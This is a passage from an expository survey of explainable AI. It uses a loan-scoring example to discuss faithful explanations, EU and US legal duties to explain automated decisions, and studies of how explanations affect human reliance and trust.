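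The paragraph may contain invented facts. It may also present an attribution as a claim about the world. If body weight raised a model's estimate of someone's risk of diabetes, it doesn't follow that losing weight would lower the actual risk. An earlier system, Explingo, uses a second language model to catch errors by grading each text for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The first model rewrites the text if the average grade is too low. But Explingo produces the same text for everybody.

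*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes XstrAI, a system that writes separate explanations for patients, clinicians and data scientists. It first stores the prediction, the SHAP values, the meaning of each input and a list of forbidden claims on a card that no later step can change. Three language-model agents then work from the card. The first plans what to mention, in what order and in what tone. The second writes the text, and the third checks it against the card and either accepts it or sends it back, at most twice. The writer and the reviewer use model families from different companies, because language models tend to favour text written by models in their own family.

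In one case, a draft for a patient listed hypertension and gender among the reasons a model had predicted a stroke, although both had counted against that prediction. The reviewer noticed and returned the draft. The same mistake could occur with the refused loan if the letter listed income among the reasons for refusal, because the applicant gained points for income compared with a self-employed person on a lower income.

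Musicco and colleagues compared XstrAI with 11 other set-ups on 208 cases from public data on diabetes and stroke. Three language models from other model families ranked the texts for each audience. XstrAI came first for patients and clinicians, though the judges agreed much less about the texts for clinicians than about the others. For data scientists it came third, behind two set-ups that only described the reader in a single prompt.

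The researchers also checked each text against its card. They extracted the text's claims about each input, once with fixed rules and once with another language model, and compared values, directions and order. The fixed rules often missed ordinary phrasing and found the right direction for only 7.5% of the inputs in Explingo's texts, while the language model found it for 99.9%. Even when the language model did the extraction, XstrAI's texts for patients gave the right direction for only 69.8% of inputs. Its texts for the other two audiences scored 100%, and single-prompt texts for patients scored about 99%.

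The patient texts that the judges liked best were the least faithful on this measure, even though a reviewer was instructed to check the directions of inputs' effects. Some of the shortfall may come from vague wording rather than reversed directions. XstrAI deliberately leaves numbers out of its texts for patients, so they score zero on the check on values. But a vague text still leaves out much of the explanation if the patient can't tell whether an input raised or lowered the prediction.

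XstrAI also changed the order of the inputs for patients. It moved those a person can change, such as body mass index, up by an average of 0.62 places, and the rest, such as age, down by an average of 0.31. Musicco and colleagues defend this as a way to give patients information they can act on. But their own rules forbid the system from giving lifestyle advice, and many readers will take a changeable input at the top of a list as advice.

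The effect could be worse for the refused applicant. In the comparison with a better-paid employee, self-employment has the largest attribution and debt has the smallest. A text that puts changeable inputs first might start with debt and end with self-employment, although the applicant would need to know about self-employment to contest the refusal.

Fifteen people, five for each audience, rated some of XstrAI's texts on a scale from 1 to 5. Lay readers standing in for patients gave 4.2 for how well they understood the factors behind the prediction, but only 3.0 for whether the text increased their trust in the system. Clinicians gave 4.7 and 4.1. These few ratings can't show whether the readers understood correctly, and checking a text against the card can't show whether the prediction was right. The diabetes model was correct in only 68% of test cases, so even a perfectly faithful text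 would often explain a wrong prediction.

### When selection becomes persuasion

Whoever decides what an explanation includes can influence what the reader thinks. Miller points out that the explainer may want to win trust while the listener wants to understand, and suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes serve the explainer better. NIST's accuracy principle rules that out but still allows choosing among true statements, so the lender could mention only income and never the doubled debt. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, direct designers to research on impression management, or how people control information to influence what others think of them, and to the debate about its ethics.

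Tomsett and colleagues note that the system's owner ultimately decides how much each role may see. Owners can have good reasons to withhold information, such as protecting other people's personal data. Lenders also worry that applicants will game the score. A self-employed applicant who knew the rule might set up a company and become its employee, which would add 15 points without making repayment any more likely. But the same secrecy would also hide a rule that the lender couldn't justify.

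One reply is to put explanations in layers, with a short letter on top and the full calculation underneath for anyone who wants it. The lender then chooses only what applicants see first, and they can still find out the rest. This works only for people who read past the letter, so the letter has to include whatever a person would need in order to object.

Another reply is to let people ask follow-up questions, which Liao and Varshney regard as essential because explanation is social. People can then supply the foil themselves instead of relying on the lender's guess. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes a standard from the engineering association IEEE under which users might ask "what would you do if ...?" as well as "why did you do that?". But an applicant with no reason to suspect the employment rule would probably never ask about it.

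A lender can also state the limits of its explanation. Zhong proposes recording the source, assumptions and limitations of every claim in an explanation. The lender could then tell the applicant that its letter mentions only some of the changes that would have led to approval, and an auditor could trace each sentence to its evidence. Zhong accepts that such a record doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful or that its reader understood it.

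These measures work better if someone can compare the versions that different readers received. A regulator who has both the formula and the applicant's letter can ask whether the applicant would have acted differently after seeing the formula. For example, an applicant who hears only about income might spend a year looking for extra work, but might have complained the same day if they had also known that the lender would have approved an employee.

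## What the law says people must be told

The law sometimes decides how much a lender must tell a refused applicant. In the EU, the main rule is Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It lets people ask an organisation whether it has made an automated decision about them, and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this includes an explanation of the decision about them. The GDPR mentions a right to such an explanation only in recital 71, an introductory remark that guides courts but isn't binding. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who helped to devise counterfactual explanations, argued in 2017 with the philosopher Luciano Floridi that the GDPR contained no such right. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) notes that France and Hungary wrote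 such a right into their national laws. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) recognised the right in February 2025, in a dispute about a phone contract.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her as a poor risk. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company appealed, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it hadn't already told her. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR because it had told CK only that her score gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data, which didn't let her understand how the score came about.

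That ruling was final, but the company told her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK went to court again. This time the court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company owed her at least four things:

- the personal data behind the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that each factor received in her case
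- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check all this.

There was good reason to want a check, because the information the company gave CK showed a very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of the favourable score would not have faithfully explained the refusal.

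The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision works and of its result. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, and the court's main argument was that they can't do either effectively unless they understand the reasons for the decision. The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. If the Vienna court confirms that CK had two conflicting results, the company must explain the difference between them.

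To meet this duty, an explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. But a company can't refuse to explain a decision on the ground that the calculation is too complex. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

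It would be risky for a lender to treat the suggestion about different data as permission to say only that a debt of 10 would have brought approval. The judgment requires that people can tell which of their data went into the decision, and this explanation omits employment status, which the lender's formula also used. The lender should at least add that debt counts twice for the self-employed.

Applicants also have a right, under the opening words of Article 15(1), to see their data and check that it is correct. An applicant who owed 10 would use this right, rather than the right to an explanation, to find out that the lender had recorded a debt of 15.

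If a company believes that an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU found that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An authority that sees the protected information can also check whether an explanation is faithful, which an applicant usually can't do alone. The process can be slow. More than five years passed between CK's first victory in court and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then went back to Vienna.

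### When a score counts as a decision

The phone operator turned CK away, but Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the assessment. That duty follows from a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman called OQ in the court papers asked SCHUFA for her data after a lender refused her a loan because of its negative report. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

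Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The CJEU (2023) held that a credit agency's calculation of a score can itself be such a decision if the agency's client "draws strongly" on it. The case involved the German credit agency SCHUFA, and the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was insufficient. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the bank might owe one it couldn't give, because banks generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

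The ruling also affects whether such decisions are lawful, because Article 22 prohibits them unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid authorisation for SCHUFA's scores.

The court didn't specify how strongly a client must rely on a score. If the lender buys its scores from an agency and refuses everyone below 20, the agency has made the decision and must explain it. But if loan officers approve four in ten applicants who score below 20 after looking at their savings, the agency can argue that the officers decide. An applicant might then have no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), even though the low score made refusal more likely.

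### Two newer duties in the EU

Two newer rules can apply even when a person makes the final decision. One is Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. The other is Article 18(8) of the second Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026 through each country's national law.

| Rule | When it applies | Who must explain | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
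| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision significantly affects someone | Whoever made that decision, possibly a credit agency | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision on a listed high-risk system, and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The organisation using the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
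| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A check of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |

For most borrowers, the directive is probably the most useful of the three. It puts the duty on the lender they dealt with and lets them ask that lender to review the assessment and the decision. But it protects only people who borrow for private purposes, so the self-employed applicant couldn't rely on it for a business loan.

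Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The AI Act also leaves the GDPR intact, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A business borrower might therefore depend on Article 86 if a loan officer made the final decision. The lender would have to explain what part the score played in that decision, but it is less clear whether the article also requires the lender to explain how the system arrived at the score.

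It is also uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems in areas such as employment and essential services from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act lists credit scoring among these systems. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act. In the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with listed exceptions, and Article 86 is not one of them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* also notes that duties the amendments don't address keep their original dates.

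Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk systems, and that legislators could have postponed the article but didn't.

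### Documents about the whole system

Most of the AI Act's explanation duties are not owed to the people affected by decisions. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) distinguishes Article 86 from two duties of the provider, the company that supplies the system. The provider must prepare technical documentation on the system's design, logic, parameters and performance. It must also give deployers, the organisations that use the system, instructions on its purpose, its limits and how to interpret its outputs.

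These documents are closer to global explanations. For the loan model, the technical documentation would set out the formula, including the doubled debt, and the instructions might warn that the score ignores savings. An authority could use them to ask whether the lender has evidence for doubling the debt. These provisions give the refused applicant no right to see the documents, and they wouldn't show why this applicant scored 10. The system's logs might show that. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* lists record keeping among the provider's duties. Deployers must also keep logs and tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

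A lender that bought its scoring system needs information from the provider to explain why it refused a loan. But the provider's duties start in December 2027, sixteen months after Article 86 appears to have taken effect. Until then, a lender might owe an explanation that it can't give, which is the problem the CJEU wanted to avoid in the SCHUFA case. The lender can protect itself by requiring the information in its contract with the provider.

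The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which would give companies a recognised way to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

People who work with a system's outputs get little direct attention in the law. *The Bidirectional Relationship* examines a hospital system that predicts how much longer patients will need intensive care. When beds run short, a coordinator uses the predictions to help decide who can move to another ward. The AI Act mainly addresses the system's provider and the hospital, though it requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. The patient may have even less protection. If the system is high-risk only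 because it is a medical device, Article 86 doesn't apply, since that article covers only the Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons on request, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the credit law that Congress amended in 1976, a lender must state its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The regulation's official commentary says the reasons must be factors the scoring system actually used, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

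The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. A lender could therefore tell the self-employed applicant that the reasons were "income, debts and employment status" without revealing that it counts the debts twice. The GDPR requires the lender to describe the procedure it applied, which a list of factors doesn't do.

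The American rules are more precise, though, about how a lender can pick the reasons from a scoring system. Under the commentary, the lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. This limits the choice of baseline for attributions. A lender that compared self-employed applicants only with one another, so that employment status never appeared as a reason, would have difficulty defending that comparison.

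But the commentary assumes that each factor earns its own points, as on a traditional scorecard. In the loan formula, the effect of employment status depends on the debt, so someone still has to decide how to divide the points between the two factors.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, issued two circulars on AI, in 2022 and 2023. The first stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. The second stated that a lender may not pick the closest reason from the regulation's sample form if the real reason isn't there. Both circulars interpret duties in the statute and Regulation B, so withdrawing the circulars would not remove those duties.

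### Matching explanation methods to legal duties

None of these laws requires a lender to use SHAP, LIME or any other particular method. Sovrano and colleagues try to work out which methods could help. They identify the properties that each article of the AI Act requires of an explanation, then rate ten methods on those properties from 1 to 5. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature.

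| Method | Includes only inputs that matter | Omits no input that matters | Similar cases get similar explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals | 5 | 3 | 1 |

A formula combines the ratings into a score for each method and article. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score indicates a promising method but doesn't prove legal compliance.

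Some of the ratings look too high. SHAP gets the top rating for including only inputs that matter, provided that its values are exact. But even with exact values, the conditional version of SHAP can assign importance to inputs that the model never uses. An authority that relied on the rating could accept a letter that gives such an input as the reason for a refusal.

DiCE's low stability rating matters because the CJEU suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. A search for such changes could give two nearly identical applicants different advice, or give one applicant different advice on different days. Each piece of advice might be true, but applicants who compared their letters could reasonably wonder how the lender chose what to tell them.

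State and colleagues instead asked legal experts to judge explanations of a bank's automated credit decision, including SHAP values and contrasting cases with a different outcome. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on compliance depended largely on whether an explanation would help someone exercise their rights. The sample is too small to represent lawyers in general, but the CJEU used a similar standard when it tied the explanation to the right to contest a decision.

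A 2024 review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and others covered more areas of European law, including product safety and liability. They concluded that each area requires explanations to have different properties. They also found that existing methods didn't fully meet these requirements, especially for correctness and for estimating how confident one can be in an explanation. A lender therefore can't assume that an explanation satisfying one law will satisfy the others.

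The GDPR requires the lender to explain faithfully what it did, in terms the applicant can understand. A lender that rewrites attributions in plain language is responsible for any errors this introduces.

### Whether people have a moral right to an explanation

Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a moral right to explanations, whether or not the law gives them one. The argument rests on people's interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. This ability is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. Someone who knows a lender's rules can plan around them, for instance by repaying debt before applying. After a refusal, they can look for mistakes and hold the lender to account. Both are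 much harder when the rules are secret or incomprehensible, and Vredenburgh thinks the burden of explaining them is tolerable.

Vredenburgh concludes that people are entitled to both a causal explanation, which describes how the rules led to the decision, and a normative explanation, which describes what justifies the rules. For the refused applicant, the causal explanation is that debt counted twice. The normative explanation might be that self-employed people with debts default more often, if the lender has evidence for this.

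The legal duties mostly concern how a decision was calculated. State and colleagues describe guidance from EU data protection authorities that recommends telling people why the lender considers certain data relevant, but only as good practice. An applicant who accepts the calculation but objects to the rule may therefore get no answer to that objection.

Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply what defenders of the right want. A lender's model fitted to past repayments might double the debt only because doing so predicted defaults well, and nobody might know why. Taylor recommends evaluating the outcomes of automated decisions instead. Regulators could compare refusals and defaults across all applicants, which would also protect people who never complain. But such an audit could easily miss an error in one person's file,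 and it wouldn't have told CK how the company reached the assessment that lost her the contract.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further in *No Right to an Explanation*, arguing that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Vredenburgh's argument holds only if the person who receives an explanation can understand and use it, because otherwise it doesn't protect their interest in self-advocacy. If legal experts struggle with explanations of a credit decision, many applicants probably will too. Some might gain more from the Consumer Credit Directive's right to a review, because they can ask a lender to reconsider without first working out what went wrong.

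## Whether explanations help people understand and decide

Karlan and Kugelberg's objection to a right to explanation depends on whether people can understand and use the explanations they get. Researchers test this by having people work with an AI system, some with an explanation and some without. The experiments measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. If a loan officer studies the lender's formula, this could help in four ways:

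- *Predicting the model.* The officer can tell what score a new applicant will get.
- *Spotting errors.* The officer notices when a score is wrong.
- *Deciding better.* The officer approves more of the people who will repay and fewer of those who won't.
- *Feeling informed.* The officer reports understanding the formula better, or trusting it more.

An explanation can improve people's understanding of a model, their decisions, or their feelings about it without improving the other two. A loan officer might correctly predict that the model will give a retired person with large savings a score of zero, and still refuse the loan without noticing that the score makes no sense. Feelings are the hardest outcome to interpret, because a questionnaire can measure how much people trust the model but not whether it deserves that trust.

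### Readable models and unusual apartments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Some participants saw the formula's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about an apartment or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment in the test, so the advice was nearly always the same and only its presentation differed.

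In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-input formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input formula. Following it more closely would have helped, because the formula was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. They reported more confidence in the formula, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the extra confidence wasn't warranted because the two formulas gave the same advice. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

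The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't account for this odd combination and predicted a price far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. Seeing the weights also made estimates less accurate for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with no model estimated that apartment's price most accurately.

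The second experiment used prices a tenth as high and gave similar results. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment's strange mix of rooms. In the fourth, they tested this by showing some participants a red warning that the apartment was unusual. The warning improved people's estimates, and among those who saw it, the weights did not make estimates significantly worse.

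The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the advice. If u₁ is a person's first estimate, m the model's prediction and u₂ the final estimate, the weight of advice is

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Someone who first says $600,000, sees a prediction of $800,000 and settles on $700,000 has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the simplest readable formula as for the eight-input formula with hidden weights. Attributing the hidden formula's predictions to a human expert instead of a model also made no significant difference.

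These participants were lay people pricing apartments, and loan officers might learn from experience which cases a formula handles badly. Still, the results support showing the officer the short on-screen note that the score ignores savings, rather than a printout of the formula. The researchers already knew which apartments were odd when they wrote their warning. A lender would first have to find its unusual applicants, perhaps with a second model trained to detect them, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest.

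### Overrating what one has learned

People often believe they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for this illusion in people who had seen SHAP values for a model that used 100 decision trees to predict loan defaults from seven inputs. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests at a time, with inputs that raised the predicted risk shaded red and those that lowered it shaded blue. They could load more requests or invent their own.

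A group of 107 crowd workers first saw predictions without explanations and rated their understanding at an average of 4.33 out of 7. After they explored the SHAP values, their average rating rose to 4.75. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. They answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, they rated their understanding at 3.64, lower than their initial rating.

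Another 40 people took part under a moderator's supervision. They explored the explanations for almost ten minutes, compared with under four for the crowd workers, but still answered an average of only 2.85 questions correctly. Their self-rating fell from 4.60 to 3.73.

The test was demanding, since six questions asked for the predicted risk to within a fifth of the scale. Wrong answers were often only one step off. Everyone saw the SHAP values before taking the test, so the study can't show whether the values helped people predict the model. It does show that people's sense of their own understanding was unreliable. Answering the questions didn't significantly lower either group's self-rating, but seeing the correct answers did. Loan officers and applicants seldom see such answers.

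*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) reports that non-experts made more mistakes as explanations of a heart-disease risk model became more complex, but didn't rate the complex explanations as significantly harder to understand. Developers who rely on such ratings could therefore release explanations that many readers misunderstand.

### Deciding with an AI's advice

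Many studies had reported that people decide better when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI alone would have done better than the people using its advice. If an AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it, even a nonsensical explanation, will improve their decisions. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The first three rows of this table come from the earlier studies, and the last comes from their own.

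| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Judging whether beer reviews are positive | 82% | 84% | 88% |

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people, which left about 100 for each version of each task after screening. On beer reviews, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. But people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and adding explanations that used LIME to highlight influential words did not improve on that. Explanations had no significant benefit on book reviews or law-school admission questions either.

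The averages conceal two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance. For a yes-or-no decision, the share that people get right is

p × a + (1 − p) × b,

where p is the AI's accuracy, a is how often people follow it when it is right, and b is how often they overrule it when it is wrong. Suppose a lender's model is right about 84 of every 100 applicants. Without explanations, loan officers follow 90% of its correct recommendations and overrule half of the wrong ones, so they decide 75.6 + 8 = 83.6 cases correctly. With explanations, they follow 95% of the correct recommendations but overrule only a quarter of the wrong ones, which gives 79.8 + 4 = 83.8. A lender that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that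 the explanations were harmless, although the officers now accept 12 wrong recommendations instead of 8.

With the book reviews, by contrast, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Most participants could recognise those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues think that seeing obvious errors may have taught them to rely on the AI less.

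The researchers also tried to discourage overreliance by presenting the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. People who doubt the AI's answer still have to find the right one. For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote the explanations using a test-preparation book. Of the people who saw them, 63% found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate, so the first group's higher opinion of the AI's help wasn't warranted.

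*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis covering 4,589 participants, found that people whose AI explained its advice did better than people without any AI, but only slightly better than people whose AI gave no explanations. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small benefit may be overstated. The type of explanation made no significant difference on average.

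Individual experiments do find benefits, but people's opinions don't reliably reveal them. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, a 2024 paper on breast cancer, describes an earlier experiment on sales forecasts. SHAP explanations improved people's decisions and led them to rely on the AI more, but didn't significantly change how much they said they trusted it. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* tested explanations on people who predicted the outcomes of loan applications. Participants found counterfactual explanations less understandable, but these explanations raised their overall accuracy and made them rely more on the AI when it was right.

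### One case or the whole model

Chromik's participants saw explanations of single predictions, while some of the people pricing apartments saw the weights of the entire formula. Those experiments differed in too many other ways to show which kind of explanation works better. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021) compared the two kinds directly. Neither was better at helping people understand how the recommender could improve, but having both was better than having either alone. Nine of 30 participants mentioned forgetting the local explanations or rarely using them, and only one mentioned not using the global explanation. These self-reports may be as unreliable as the self-ratings in the loan experiment.

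Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether global explanations are worth adding. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that it depends on the task. Global explanations tended to help when people had to judge a prediction from data, such as the risk that someone will commit another crime, but they mostly added work when people could check a prediction by reading a text. If so, they should be useful to loan officers, because an application doesn't directly show whether the person will repay.

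Global SHAP charts of a credit model may be less useful to applicants. The legal experts whom State and colleagues consulted found them unsuitable for people who want to exercise their rights, and wanted information about the individual. One expert also suspected that a chart would mislead people into thinking they could improve their chances by moving money from savings to checking.

A global chart can make developers overconfident. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with seven developers about models that predict income or risk of death. Each developer first saw the standard SHAP ranking, which orders inputs by the average size of their attributions. They then saw three other rankings, including one based on how often an input was among the three most important for a person. In the income model, capital gains came third in the standard ranking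 but were among the top three inputs for only 20% of people. A few people with very large gains had pulled up the average.

Seeing several rankings made the developers less certain about what the model had learned. One said it had "broadened my confidence intervals" on how important each input was. Another used the rankings to find patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausible value that may have been a data-entry error. It was probably reasonable for the developers to become less sure, because their earlier certainty had rested on one summary that didn't show such details. But Okeson and colleagues didn't test whether the developers understood the models better afterwards. Everyone also saw the single ranking first, so a second round of questions might have raised some doubts even without the new rankings. Several developers worried that comparing rankings would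 take too long in their daily work.

### Trust in an AI-assisted ruling

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This doesn't show that the trust was deserved, because the correlation would be the same if people had come to trust bad systems more.

ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (November 2026) describes a striking example. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, which resembles a global explanation, and another read how it had reached its recommendation, which is closer to a local one. A third group got no explanation. All ratings used seven-point scales:

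| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached this recommendation) |

The researchers attribute the extra trust to a stronger sense that the process was fair. Feeling respected was the most important part of this sense of fairness and accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. People may therefore have trusted the court more because it made the effort to explain, whatever they thought of the reasons.

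Courts have good reason to treat people with respect, and an explanation that shows a ruling is sound may rightly persuade someone not to appeal. But the experiment can't show whether participants' trust was warranted, because the ruling was imaginary and the study didn't compare right rulings with wrong ones. If explanations discourage appeals against wrong rulings as much as against right ones, they will hurt the people whom appeals protect. The CJEU reasoned that people need explanations to contest automated decisions, but participants who got one were less inclined to contest the ruling. It is uncertain whether they would behave the same way after losing a real case.

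### When people can check the explanation

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people may accept wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than they think it is worth. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easy to check, people accepted wrong advice less often than when they saw the advice alone. They accepted it more often if the explanation was hard to follow, and less often if a correct answer earned them more money.

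Explanations often fail to help, perhaps because they don't make the AI's answer easier to check. Someone who sees highlighted words in a beer review still has to read the review to know whether the AI is right, so the highlights save little effort. SHAP values for a loan application show which inputs raised the predicted risk, but not whether the applicant will repay. By contrast, a proposed route through a maze is easy to check, because following a route is much quicker than finding one.

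Similar past cases may also give people something to check a prediction against. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises experiments by Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested hints in chains of thought. Non-experts classified people from tables of personal data or from short texts. Some had AI advice with the important inputs highlighted, some had AI advice with similar examples, and a control group had no AI. Only the examples improved overall performance. On the tabular data, people who saw highlighted inputs did worse than the control group. Both the highlighting and example groups had AI advice, so the advice alone can't explain the difference between them. A loan officer might likewise learn more from seeing whether two similar borrowers repaid than from a list of attributions.

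Readers can sometimes check a language model's explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. When the model gave supporting details, people relied more on its answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the answer, but they can't detect a wrong explanation this way if it is consistent.

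The refused applicant can check the debt against a bank statement in a few minutes, but would need the lender's repayment records to find out whether self-employed people with debts default more often.

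## What one explanation tells you about the rest of the model

Imagine a second lender that scores self-employed applicants exactly as the first one does, but counts an employee's debt three times instead of once:

score = income − debt × (3 − S)

S is still 1 for the self-employed and 0 for employees. The refused applicant is self-employed, earns 40 and owes 15, and scores 10 at both lenders. At both, another thousand of income would add 1 point and another thousand of debt would subtract 2. Both lenders could truthfully tell the applicant that an income of 50 or a debt of 10 would have brought approval. But an employee who earns 40 and owes 10 scores 40 − 10 = 30 at the first lender, which approves the loan, and 40 − 30 = 10 at the second, which refuses it.

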